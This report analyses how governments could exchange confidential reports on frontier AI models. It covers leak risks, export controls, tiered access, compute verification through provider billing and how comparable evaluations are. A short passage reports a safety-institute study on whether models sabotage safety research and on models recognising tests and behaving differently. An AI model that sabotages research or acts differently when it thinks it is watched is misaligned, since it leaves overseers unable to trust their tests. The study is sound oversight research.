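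Rivals could use the dates of a training run to estimate when the model will come out, and the compute to estimate its cost and how capable it might be. They could then change their own release plans. Companies also guard their training data, partly because they paid for some of it. Belfield adds that, according to some critics, openness about the data could expose copied material and give its owners evidence for lawsuits.

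Withholding one field does not always protect it. A rival that knew the compute (9 × 10^25 FLOP) and the number of parameters (5 × 10^11) of the dense model in the earlier example could run the six-operations rule backwards to find the amount of training data:

(9 × 10^25) ÷ (6 × 5 × 10^11) = 3 × 10^13, or 30 trillion tokens.

Belfield recommends this kind of cross-checking as a way for governments to spot inconsistent reports, but it works equally well for competitors.

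Some of these facts could also move share prices. *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, in Business Standard, reports that Anthropic, recently valued at more than $900 billion, had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Once such a company is listed, an official who reads that its next model did badly in tests could sell the shares before other investors find out.

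A description of a developer's security measures could show a thief where the gaps are. Disclosing the locations of its data centres is less clearly dangerous. McKernon and colleagues would leave locations out of a registry, but Belfield argues that they will become harder to hide. A one-gigawatt cluster makes economic sense only for frontier training, and satellite images often show how such a cluster gets its power.

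The danger in sharing test results comes mostly from revealing the methods used. A criminal could learn little from a model's score on a hacking test except whether the model is worth stealing. But the prompts that got around the model's safeguards, or the code it wrote to exploit a software flaw, could be almost a set of instructions. A partner government that runs the vulnerable software could get a separate warning about the flaw.

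### National security and export controls

A home state may treat some test results as national-security information. AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) summarises a June 2026 executive order in which President Trump called for classified tests of AI models. Under the order, the National Security Agency, an American intelligence agency, administers the tests, and the government can review models before release, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Companies take part voluntarily. The results of classified tests would probably be classified too, so an American regulator couldn't include them in a routine report to 21 other countries.

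Export-control law could be an obstacle even for unclassified reports, because it applies to information as well as goods. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the American rules cover electronic transmission of non-public technical data. *Technology Definitions*, from the Pentagon's export-control agency (DTSA), reproduces the legal test, which defines controlled "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce, use or maintain an item, whether it is in a blueprint, a table or a conversation. A FLOP count would hardly meet this test, since nobody could build a model from it. A detailed account of how a developer trained its model might, if the rules controlled the model itself.

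Whether they do is unsettled. In January 2025 a Biden administration rule added the weights of certain advanced models to the export control list. The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that a new rule deleted the entry on 19 November 2026, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms the deletion.

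But the Commerce Department had already shown that it could act without such an entry. On 12 June 2026 it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before the company gave any foreign national, including its own employees in the United States, access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic couldn't screen its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. A law firm's analysis, Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), calls the step unprecedented. The department had treated using a model over the internet as an export, although its advisory opinions since 2009 had held that using cloud software was not one. On 26 June it exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos restriction. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) says that the department lifted the controls nearly three weeks after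 the letter, once Anthropic had agreed to more safeguards.

A similar letter could stop a developer from sending a technical report to the European AI Office. The legal argument might even be easier to make than for a model, because the report itself would cross the border. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that a model's weights usually stay on American servers and only access to its abilities crosses the border. The developer could challenge the letter in court, as one of Anthropic's customers did in June, but the report would be late even if the developer won.

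A federal regulator would have more freedom than a company to send the reports abroad. An exception in the export rules, eCFR's *§ 740.11 Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2026), lets US agencies send controlled items abroad for programmes with foreign governments that are authorised by law and under presidential control. If Congress authorised the exchange, this exception would probably cover it, but it excludes an agency that only passes something on for a private party as a convenience. A regulator that checked the reports and used them in its own work would therefore have a stronger claim to the exception than one that simply forwarded them. California and New York probably could not use it, because it is for federal agencies.

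The same regulation has a separate exception for supplying "cooperating governments", a listed group plus Singapore and Taiwan. The exception does not cover cybersecurity items or any civil international body whose members include governments outside that group, so a central body open to all states would not qualify. The paragraph on chemical weapons inspections is a better precedent. It lets foreign inspectors see and discuss controlled technology at American sites, provided that business information stays strictly confidential. The Commerce Department could write a similar paragraph for AI reports.

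### Keeping reports confidential

Journalists and competitors can ask a regulator for its files, so confidential reports need an exemption from public-records law. California exempts incident reports and summaries of the risks posed by developers' internal use of their models, according to the text of SB 53 in AGORA. Only staff with a specific need to know may read the summaries. Before passing on an incident report, officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

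The US federal Freedom of Information Act exempts classified material, trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The European Union's rules on access to documents also protect public security, international relations and commercial interests, but commercially sensitive information can be released if there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. A journalist might therefore obtain a document from Brussels that California would refuse to release. The agreement could require partners to refuse requests for a foreign report unless the home regulator consented, although some partners would have to change their laws to comply.

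Officials would need a personal duty of secrecy that continues after they leave, like the one for staff at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Developers might also ask for a waiting period before an official who has read their reports can join a competitor. Governments and AI companies recruit from the same small group of specialists, and a long waiting period would put some of them off government work.

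Encryption protects a report in transit, but a Bulgarian case shows that storage can be the weaker point. In July 2019 the media received a large amount of data stolen from Bulgaria's tax agency. The OECD's *Statement on the data breach in the National Revenue Agency of Bulgaria* (2019) says this included data other countries had sent automatically, some of it under the Common Reporting Standard for bank accounts. The breach did not involve the system that carries files between tax authorities. According to Tax Notes, the leak exposed the data of about 4 million living Bulgarian citizens and 1.1 million dead ones.

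The Global Forum, which oversees the exchange, suspended exchanges with Bulgaria as soon as it learned of the breach and sent in data security experts. Other countries did not have to send Bulgaria data until it had fixed the problems and passed a review. Switzerland withheld its account data for 2018, as International Adviser reported. Bulgaria's data protection commission fined the tax agency 2.5 million euros for taking too few precautions, and the agency appealed, according to BNR's *National Revenue Agency did not take enough measures*. Bulgaria was not permanently excluded, and it ratified two further exchange agreements in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Bulgaria Gazettes Decree Ratifying CARF MCAA, Addendum to MCAA-CRS* (2026).

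Every country has to pass a security assessment before it receives account data, so Bulgaria had presumably passed one. The suspension protected later data but could not recover what the thief had taken. An AI exchange could require the same kind of assessment, and if a regulator leaked reports, its partners could stop sending it routine reports but continue to send urgent warnings. Cutting the regulator off completely would also deprive people in that country of warnings about dangerous models.

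### Whether anyone would notice

The Bulgarian agency discovered the hack on the day the media received the data. If the thief had kept quiet, the agency might have taken much longer to notice. A foreign intelligence service that stole AI test results would have strong reasons to keep the theft secret.

Access logs would help detect some breaches. If an official who normally reads two reports a month opened 40 in one night, software could raise an alarm. But an official who photographed the two reports on her own desk would leave no unusual trace, and a skilled intruder might alter the logs. If partners read the reports on a central system, an authority suspected of a breach would at least be unable to alter the logs.

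The home regulator could also give each partner a slightly different copy, for example by rewording a few sentences. If a newspaper then printed a passage, the regulator could tell whose copy it came from. This wouldn't work if only the numbers leaked, and altering the numbers would make the reports less reliable.

Misuse would be harder to detect than a leak. If a tax authority miscalculates a bill from a country-by-country report, the company can contest the bill, but if a trade ministry used a foreign developer's report to advise a local competitor, the developer would have nothing to contest. The agreement could let partners audit one another's access logs, which would show whether someone in the trade ministry had opened the file, but not whether a colleague had told them what it said.

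### Three levels of access

Because detection is unreliable, the safest protection is to send the most sensitive material to fewer partners. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each partner independently has a 2 percent chance of a serious leak in any year. The chance of at least one such leak in a year would be about 35 percent with 21 partners (1 − 0.98^21) and about 11 percent with six.

An exchange could send every partner a basic notice, send a smaller group a fuller report, and leave some material with the home regulator. The table below applies this to the eight fields in Belfield, plus test results, which don't exist before training. Belfield distinguishes between the public and trusted actors such as home governments, so the table's division among foreign partners is an inference.

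| Field | Every partner | Smaller group | Home regulator only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training dates | Quarter in which training should end | Exact dates | – |
| Expected compute | Range | Figure and method of calculation | – |
| Training data | Whether it includes biological sequence data | Amount, and steps against tampering | Suppliers and contracts |
| Expected capability | Whether the model may approach a risk threshold | Full forecast | – |
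| Monitoring during training | Confirmation that a plan exists | Summary of the plan | Details that reveal weaknesses |
| Computing clusters | Owner and country | Total capacity and energy source | Exact location, if not already public |
| Security | Whether it meets the company's commitments | Security level on a common scale | Physical, staff and cyber measures |
| Evaluators | Names and time allowed | Resources and support | – |
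| Test results | Which danger thresholds the model crossed | Scores and test conditions | Prompts that defeat safeguards; exploit code |

The common scale for security could be the one RAND, an American research institute, uses to rate protection against theft, from level 1 to level 5. Belfield would let a company state publicly that its security is sufficient and give the exact level only to trusted actors.

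Deciding who belongs to the smaller group is difficult. If the home state chose its closest allies, other states could fairly complain that they were getting inferior safety information. The group could instead admit any partner that passed a strict security assessment. This would still favour rich countries, but a poorer country would know what it had to do to join, and other countries could help pay for the secure systems it needed.

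The agreement should also set the access level of each field in advance, so that access doesn't depend on favours. Commenting on the American proposal of 2024, IAPS similarly recommended clear criteria for when the regulator should share information and with whom. A home state will still want to withhold some fields for national security, but it should have to mark them as withheld so that partners don't mistake them for blank fields.

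### What partners could do with a report

An AI agreement could follow the tax rule that a report may prompt an examination but not settle its outcome. No such text appears to exist for AI, but a draft might allow a receiving authority to use a report to:

- assess the risks that a model poses to people, public services and infrastructure in its territory;
- prepare emergency plans and warn the operators of hospitals, banks or power grids, without showing them the report;
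- decide which models to test and what to ask the home regulator;
- publish statistics that do not identify a developer.

The draft would forbid the authority to:

- give the report to a company, a state-owned laboratory or a ministry that promotes domestic industry;
- use it to negotiate a price or choose between bidders for a public contract;
- trade on it, or help anyone else to do so;
- use it to plan cyberattacks or develop weapons;
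- fine a developer or ban a model on the strength of the report alone.

Some legitimate uses would come close to these limits. Suppose a health ministry is about to buy a model for its hospitals, and the AI regulator has read in a confidential report that the model often leaks private data. The regulator shouldn't keep quiet, but rival bidders would have reason to complain if it showed the ministry the report. It could instead run its own leak test on every competing model and give the ministry those results. Testing takes time and skilled staff, so small states might want to share a testing service.

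Cyber defence raises a harder problem. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which warns companies and public bodies about attacks, is part of GCHQ, an intelligence agency that also conducts offensive operations. The centre is an obvious recipient for a report on a model's hacking skills, but a developer could reasonably doubt that GCHQ would use the report only for defence. A separate team with its own access rights would reduce the risk, but nobody outside the agency could easily confirm that the separation worked.

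The rule against fining a developer based on the report alone would encourage developers to be candid, but it should not prevent an authority from acting in an emergency. If a report shows that a model is helping people make a nerve agent, the receiving state needs to be able to restrict access before discussing the evidence with the home regulator.

### The case for publishing instead

Most of these difficulties would disappear if developers published the reports. Nobody can leak a public document or gain an unfair advantage by reading it, and published information largely falls outside American export controls. Countries without a frontier developer or a secure computer system would learn as much as anyone else. Independent researchers could find mistakes that a few busy officials missed.

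Belfield sees substantial public benefits in openness about training dates, compute, data and expected capabilities, though he weighs them against the commercial costs. For example, schools and job centres could prepare for a new model if they knew when to expect it, and companies could compare their testing plans and try to match the best. The findings at the start of SB 53 say more broadly that transparency can advance "accountability, competition, and public trust". Developers already publish much of this information with each release, so some of their arguments for secrecy look exaggerated.

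The argument for publishing the reports is persuasive for most of the basic notice, but it fails for security measures and methods of defeating safeguards, which criminals could use. It is also doubtful for early reports on unreleased models. If a company had to announce that it would finish training in June, a rival might cut short its own testing to release a model in May. Developers can also be franker in confidential reports, because their lawyers would probably remove awkward results from public ones.

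Delaying publication would answer some of these objections. The home regulator could publish the exact compute figure, the training dates and the developer's forecast of the model's capabilities a year after release, unless the developer showed that a particular item was still dangerous. Rivals would gain little from year-old figures, but researchers could check whether the developer's forecast was correct and whether the evaluators it named had done the tests.

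## How reports could be checked

Outside researchers can test published figures but not confidential reports, so regulators would have to check those themselves. A developer might not file at all, might give a wrong figure for training compute, or might send test results that are wrong or can't be compared with another company's. Other companies' records can reveal missing filings and wrong compute figures, because training requires chips and electricity and is usually very expensive. Those records don't reveal wrong test results, so someone has to repeat the test when a result is in doubt.

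Governments do little of this checking now. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on compute figures that developers reported themselves, and that none had an independent technical way to verify them.

### A second report from the compute provider

Many developers rent their chips, and the company that rents them out can give a regulator its own account of a training run to compare with the developer's report. Heim and colleagues want compute providers to keep records on their largest customers, verify some of what those customers claim, and cut off the ones that break the rules. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) had earlier described how providers could identify those customers. The scheme is based on the "know-your-customer" rule in banking, which requires banks to identify clients before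 serving them.

Under one proposed scheme, a compute provider would track each customer's chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) and convert them into FLOP. Before a customer reached a set threshold, the provider would ask for proof of incorporation, a tax number or similar identifier, the names of its directors and ultimate owners, and a general description of what it wanted the chips for. The threshold might start at about the compute used to train GPT-4. The provider would check the answers against government registries and keep the records.

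Egan and Heim would have providers report only "high-risk" customers to the government, such as those on sanctions lists or with strong links to a country of concern. They were partly addressing a gap in American export controls, which stopped Chinese companies from buying advanced chips but not from renting them. An exchange would need providers to report every customer above the threshold, because a developer that fails to file may be a respectable company with no foreign links.

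Providers would often report to a different regulator from the one that needs the information. If a Canadian developer trained a model in Norway, for example, the data centre's operator would report to the Norwegian regulator rather than the Canadian one. Regulators would therefore have to exchange providers' reports as well as developers' reports, and both would need to use the same company identifiers. If Norway then reported a large Canadian customer that had filed nothing in Canada, the Canadian regulator would know which company to ask about the missing report.

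The split training runs that worried Trager are harder to track. Heim and colleagues recommend that providers estimate how fast a customer is computing as well as how much computing they do in total, because a short period at frontier speed can be part of a much larger run. Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information with one another, though they would first need guidance on American competition law. Regulators could avoid that legal problem by adding up the reports themselves, as the bank supervisors do.

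### What a provider can see

Heim and colleagues examined providers' privacy policies and interviewed six companies to find out what the providers know about their customers. The table summarises their findings.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | What it shows | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, address and payment details | Yes | Who is paying | Customers can give false details |
| Type and number of chips, and hours of use | Yes, for billing | The most computing the customer could have done | Very hard to falsify, but says little about purpose |
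| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Whether many machines are working on one job | Customers can disguise the pattern, probably at some cost in speed |
| How busy each chip is | Some providers do | Roughly how much computing took place | As above |
| Code, training data and settings | No, by design | What the customer is actually doing | Providers promise not to look |

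A compute provider cannot normally tell which model a customer is training, what data went into it, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. The same chips could train one large model, train several small ones, or run a model that answers questions from the public.

Software can guess the type of job from patterns in power use and chip activity. In experiments that Heim and colleagues cite, it was right 95 percent of the time across ten kinds of AI model. They warn that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to the government. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 large jobs a year, ten of them frontier training runs, and the software misjudges 5 percent of each kind. It would flag nine or ten of the training runs along with about 50 other jobs, so roughly five flags in six would be false. Heim and colleagues suggest asking customers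 to declare their jobs and using the software to look for declarations that don't match the observed patterns.

### Matching the two reports

Suppose the developer of the 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP model rents all its chips from one provider, which bills it for 150 million chip-hours over the 91 days of training. The final run took 40,000 chips for the whole period, or 87.4 million chip-hours. A regulator that compared only this run with the bill would find a huge gap, because developers also use chips for experiments and for serving customers. The reporting form would therefore have to ask about all the rented hours:

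| Use | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Final training, including reinforcement learning | 87.4 |
| Experiments and failed runs | 20.0 |
| Running models for users | 40.0 |
| Total declared by the developer | 147.4 |
| Total billed by the provider | 150.0 |
| Unexplained | 2.6 |

Small gaps are normal, since machines break down and billing periods rarely match reporting periods. What matters is whether the unexplained hours could hide a model that the developer should have reported. If each chip has a top speed of 10^15 operations a second and no large run sustains more than 40 percent of that, one chip-hour yields at most

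10^15 × 3,600 × 0.4 = 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP.

The missing 2.6 million chip-hours could therefore have produced at most 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the European threshold of 10^25, so the regulator need not investigate further. If the provider had billed 190 million chip-hours, the gap would be 42.6 million, enough for 6.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A European regulator should then ask what the chips were used for. A regulator with a threshold of 10^26 would not need to, because the gap would have to be about 69 million chip-hours to reach that threshold.

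This test is safer than a fixed percentage. A 5 percent tolerance on 150 million chip-hours would leave 7.5 million unexplained, and about 6.9 million would be enough to reach the European threshold. Regulators would also have to carry small gaps forward, since gaps of 2.6 million hours in each of three quarters add up to 7.8 million. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) applies similar reasoning to treaties that forbid large training runs. A data centre would have to account for enough of its chips' work that the unexplained hours would be too few for a violation.

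Matching the hours doesn't show whether the developer's FLOP figure is right, so the regulator also has to compare that figure with the hours declared for the final run. At top speed, 87.4 million chip-hours would give 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. If the chips sustained between 30 and 40 percent of top speed, the true figure lies between 9.4 × 10^25 and 1.26 × 10^26. The developer's figure of 1.1 × 10^26 is near the middle of that range.

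Suppose the developer had reported 6 × 10^25 for the same run. Even with the 30 percent error the European Commission accepts, the true figure could be no higher than 7.8 × 10^25, which is still below the range the chip-hours support. The regulator should ask why, though the reason may be innocent. A faulty network might have kept the chips waiting for data, or the developer might have left out reinforcement learning because its home state doesn't count it.

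### How much matching would help

Tax research suggests that reports can be much more accurate when a second source reports the same information. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment in Denmark with more than 40,000 taxpayers, about half of whom the tax authority audited thoroughly. People had hidden almost none of the income that employers or banks also reported to the authority, but a substantial share of the income that no one else reported.

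The effect on AI developers would probably be smaller. A Danish employer reports the same sum that the employee must declare, but a compute provider reports chip-hours, which the regulator can convert only roughly into FLOP. In the example, a developer that had used 1.26 × 10^26 FLOP could report 9.4 × 10^25, just below the American threshold, without contradicting the provider's report. Providers could narrow this range by measuring how busy the chips were, as some already do.

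Providers also need a reason to file reports. Egan and Heim point out that from 1972 to 1985, American regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting duties, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Customers also became more evasive, so the authorities may still have missed some activity.

Matching is weakest when a developer owns its data centres, because the same company then fills in both reports, much like the Danish taxpayer whose income nobody else reports. Heim and colleagues would still apply the rules to companies that supply their own computing. These records would make careless mistakes easier to find but would do much less to expose deliberate falsehoods, since the company could make both sets of figures agree.

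Close partnerships create a milder version of the problem, because a provider that earns billions from one developer has little incentive to get it into trouble. Heim and colleagues mention OpenAI's ties to Microsoft, and Anthropic's to Amazon and Google.

### Chip counts, electricity and inspections

A developer with its own data centres has to buy chips and electricity from someone else. Sales records could show that it owns 60,000 advanced chips when its reports account for only 40,000. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and scattered data centres can increasingly work together on one model. But chip records don't show how heavily the chips are used, and smuggled chips would be missing from them.

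Electricity use is a rough guide to computing activity. Ansari cites BLOOM, a language model whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. If each of the 40,000 chips in the example drew 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling, the cluster would use 56 megawatts, more than 370 times as much. A load that size is hard to hide from the power company, but a climate simulation can look much the same in power data. Ansari found no published study of how often such data would lead to false alarms.

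Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to check that none are removed. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start this immediately if they agreed to let the inspectors in. A chip count shows only what a data centre could do, so a verifier could also repeat part of the declared training and see whether the results match. The verifier would have to do this in a computing facility that both sides trusted with the developer's secrets, and none appears to exist.

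Reports might eventually be checked against operation counts recorded by the chips themselves. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track its operations, but Ansari notes that engineers designed them to find faults, not to resist tampering. The more secure designs have no working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that it would take another four years to get enough of the new chips into use.

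| Check | What it could show | Readiness | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's billing records | Chips and hours for each customer | Usable now, according to Ansari | Leaves out developers' own data centres |
| Know-your-customer rules | Who is renting | Near term, according to Ansari | Customers can use several providers |
| Electricity meters | That a large cluster is running | Usable now for rough detection, according to Ansari | Other heavy computing looks similar |
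| Inspection | Number of chips on site | Possible now, according to Scher and Thiergart | Needs physical access |
| Repeating part of a run | Whether the declared work took place | Needs a jointly trusted facility | Risk to trade secrets |
| Secure counters on chips | Operations performed | Several years away, according to Ansari | Older chips lack them |

Scher and Thiergart say that most of the methods they review need years of research before they can be used. But they set a very high standard because they imagined the United States and China checking each other, each able to use a state's resources to cheat. An exchange between friendly regulators would mostly have to catch mistakes and evasion by companies, whose employees, accountants and lenders can contradict a false report. Scher and Thiergart also expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews, neither of which needs new hardware,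 to work well for many kinds of claim.

An independent auditor could do several of these checks together. The auditor would read the training logs, invoices and electricity bills at the company's offices and send the regulator only the conclusion, so no foreign official would have to see the originals. The auditors that Illinois will require from 2028, for example, could also reconcile a developer's compute figures.

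Developers usually pay their auditors and control what the auditors see, which makes independence difficult. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that independent evaluators must be able to choose their methods and publish their findings without undue influence. Evaluators also need the means to repeat their tests and an institution that lasts beyond a single project. The paper's argument concerns tests of AI models, but a financial auditor who depended on the client for every document and contract renewal would have much the same problem.

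### When laboratories test the same model

A regulator that doubts a capability result, such as how well a model can hack, has to test the model again because invoices don't show capabilities. The second result may differ even if both laboratories are honest and competent.

*A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2024) describes the network's first joint test, in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in late 2024. They used the same two public sets of questions, one on school mathematics and one on reading comprehension.

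| Score (percent) | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 0.5 |
| Reading (SQuAD2.0) | 77.5 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

The mathematics scores at first differed by more than six points. The institutes compared their code and the model's answers, and traced the difference to how their software picked the final answer out of the text and the maximum answer length it allowed. Once they aligned these details, the gap shrank to less than two points.

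The reading scores differed because the institutes had deliberately given the model different instructions. The American team told it to reason step by step and spent extra time improving the wording, while the other two used basic instructions. Both approaches are reasonable, since the American score better reflects what the model can do with help and the other two are closer to what a casual user might get.

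The British and American reading scores were 9.4 points apart, yet each had a margin of error of less than half a point. The margins covered random variation within each laboratory's method but not the choice of method. A partner regulator that received the two scores under different model names could easily have concluded that one model was much better than the other.

There is little published evidence on how closely different laboratories' results agree. In the second joint test, on safety in several languages, Singapore ran all the tests for ten languages itself, according to Adan and colleagues. In the third, on agents, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office all ran hacking tests but each varied different settings, so the exercise was better suited to measuring the effect of those settings than to comparing laboratories. Adan and colleagues, writing in November 2026, found no later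 exercise. The clearest comparison therefore involves three laboratories, one model and two tests that were probably already too easy for leading models.

### What changes an agent's score

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise. The institutes gave two openly released models 119 hacking puzzles, most with ten attempts each, and changed one condition at a time. To solve a puzzle, a model had to find a hidden piece of text by running commands on a simulated computer.

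The number of attempts made a large difference. On the easier set of 79 puzzles, one model solved 45 in some attempts but not others, and the other model did so with 39. A model that solves a puzzle 30 percent of the time has a 97 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.7^10). A developer could therefore report 30 percent or 97 percent for the same skill, depending on whether it counted the average attempt or the best of ten.

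Doubling the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens per attempt brought almost no extra successes, though Seah and colleagues caution that stronger models might make better use of the larger budget. Changing the instructions or removing a single tool had no significant effect in their main analysis, because the models often found another way to do the same thing. Instructions had mattered far more in the reading test of 2024, so a regulator can't assume that a setting that had little effect in one test will have little effect in the next. Raising the randomness of the models' answers hurt the performance of only one of the two models. The main analysis and the closing recommendations name different models as the one affected, a small example of how easily results can be misreported.

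Faults in the test were a bigger problem. A search of the records found signs of them, such as missing files or connections that timed out, in 13 percent of one model's failures and 40 percent of the other's. In one puzzle, the instructions named a file that did not exist, which caused four failures in ten attempts. A laboratory that fixed the faults might get a higher score for the same model, and a government that relied on the lower score would underestimate what the model could do.

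Language also affects the results. One of the models behaved safely in 57 percent of English tasks involving fraud or private data and in 47 percent of the same tasks in Farsi. Canadian researchers found that some apparently safe behaviour in Farsi occurred because the model failed to use the translated tools, and they expect models to become less safe in Farsi as the models become more skilled. The automated judges that scored the answers were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A Kenyan regulator with only English results would know rather little about how the model behaves with Kenyan users.

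### Models that notice the test

A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. It could refuse a harmful request it would otherwise carry out, or perform worse than it can. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes tests of whether four models from Anthropic and OpenAI would sabotage safety research while working as assistants in an AI laboratory. The British institute found no sabotage but said that the models' possible awareness of being tested complicated the result. A model might also sabotage research only when it was very confident that it would not be caught.

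The institute could read the full reasoning that Anthropic's models wrote before acting, but it did not have this access for OpenAI's GPT-5. Reading the reasoning can reveal that a model suspects it is being tested, so a finding of "no sabotage" rests on stronger evidence for Anthropic's models than for GPT-5. A report form that recorded only the result would omit this difference.

### What a comparable result would state

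The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has begun to agree on rules for testing models. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises testers always to score answers in the same way when they compare models. Whether they should also use the same instructions and settings depends on what they want to know. To bring out a model's best performance, they may need to adapt the instructions.

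This guidance doesn't cover the tests that a foreign government would most want to read about, which are tests of agents and attempts to defeat a model's safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute, which coordinates the network in 2026, says that how to test whole AI systems is an open question. How to score agents is also far from settled, as METR's widely varying estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed.

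Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* offers a starting point for the test conditions that a common form should list. It asks testers to disclose, among other things, the purpose, method, settings, uncertainty and any conflict of interest. Combined with the lessons of the joint tests, this suggests that each result in an exchange should state:

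- the question that the test was meant to answer, and whether the score shows typical use or the model's best performance;
- the exact version of the model, and whether its safeguards were on;
- the set of tasks, their language, and whether the model might have seen them in training;
- the instructions, tools, token budget and number of attempts;
- who or what scored the answers, how it treated cheating, and how often a person checked;
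- the margin of error, and how many failures came from faults in the test;
- any sign that the model recognised the test, and whether the testers could read its reasoning;
- who ran the test, and who paid for it.

A hacking result might then read: "12 of 40 tasks solved on a single attempt, with safeguards off, command-line tools and 2.5 million tokens." With so few tasks, the 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 18 to 45 percent. If a rival's model solved 15 of the 40, the regulator would have no good reason to conclude that it was better at hacking.

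Even a full description doesn't prove that the developer tested the model it later released. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the test inside a protected part of the chip that can confirm which model is running without exposing it. They expect simple versions of this soon, but doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. Until then, the home regulator could repeat a few tests, chosen without notice, on the version the public uses.

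Not every partner could do the same. Adan and colleagues found no record that either Kenya or Canada had run the models in any of the joint tests, although both had translated tasks and analysed results. Partners like these could ask a better-equipped institute to repeat a test for them. Adan and colleagues propose giving every participant direct access to the models and the lead on at least one part of a joint test, so that each could choose some of the questions.

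The test questions need protection because developers may train later models on any that become public, deliberately or not, making the scores a poor measure of capability. The Canadian department suggests that bodies like the network's members keep some questions private. In an exchange, the home regulator could keep a private reserve set and use it only when a result is disputed.

Settling such disputes takes time. In 2024, experts from the three institutes met every week for about two months, even though anyone could download the model and read the questions they were using. For an unreleased model, they would also need the developer's code and the model's answers to questions about hacking or weapons, which are among the records a home regulator would be least willing to send abroad.

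## Which states would take part, and why

Most of the reports in an exchange would come from the United States. Epoch AI's list of large models, which stops in mid-2025, includes twelve developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP: seven American, three Chinese, one French and one Saudi. If 22 states joined an exchange, including those four, and each developer filed one report a year, the United States would send each partner seven reports and get five back. China would send three and get nine, while France and Saudi Arabia would each send one and get eleven. The other 18 states would receive twelve reports and send none.

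The states that most need AI developers' reports have the fewest to offer in exchange. Tax authorities exchange reports on more equal terms, because most rich countries have some multinationals of their own and many subsidiaries of foreign ones.

### What each kind of state would gain and lose

The United States has the weakest reason to join. Its officials can already talk to the leading developers and test some models early, and three of the five foreign reports would have to come from China. It would also lose some influence, because allies that want to know about a new American model now have to ask Washington or the company. In return, American developers could report to one regulator instead of many, and partner governments could tell that regulator how American models behave in foreign hospitals and offices.

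Records from data centres abroad might interest Washington more. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its export rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. A Malaysian compute provider's records would show who rents the chips, while a licence shows only where they are going. States with large data centres therefore have something to trade even if they have no AI developers, though this is an inference and no government is known to have offered such records.

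Those states would also risk losing business, because customers who value secrecy could rent chips in a country whose providers don't report. Malaysia would also risk friction with China, its largest trading partner, because it would in effect be telling the United States what Chinese companies were doing on Malaysian territory.

Countries that use AI models but don't develop them have the most to gain. To take part, they would mainly need to store the reports securely, have trained staff and accept limits on how they could use the reports. In return, they could share reports of local incidents and results of tests in their own languages, which developers and host governments often lack.

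Some states are trying to move from using models to making them. At a summit in Paris on 2 December, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technology over the past year, and that Europe should invest where its dependence was riskiest. According to Boursorama's *Huit géants industriels européens s'engagent sur des projets* (2026), the French developer Mistral and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML plan to build European computing capacity for advanced models. The Paris Peace Forum (2025) presented a similar proposal from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and several institutes for states to pool computing infrastructure, data and talent. If such a project produced a frontier model, its members would have a report to exchange that other governments wanted.

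### What governments did in 2026

At the G7 summit in June, French President Emmanuel Macron urged rich democracies to work together on regulating advanced AI, just after the US government had barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models. According to SecurityWeek, Macron thought it was good that American officials recognised the danger, but called their reaction "strictly nationalist".

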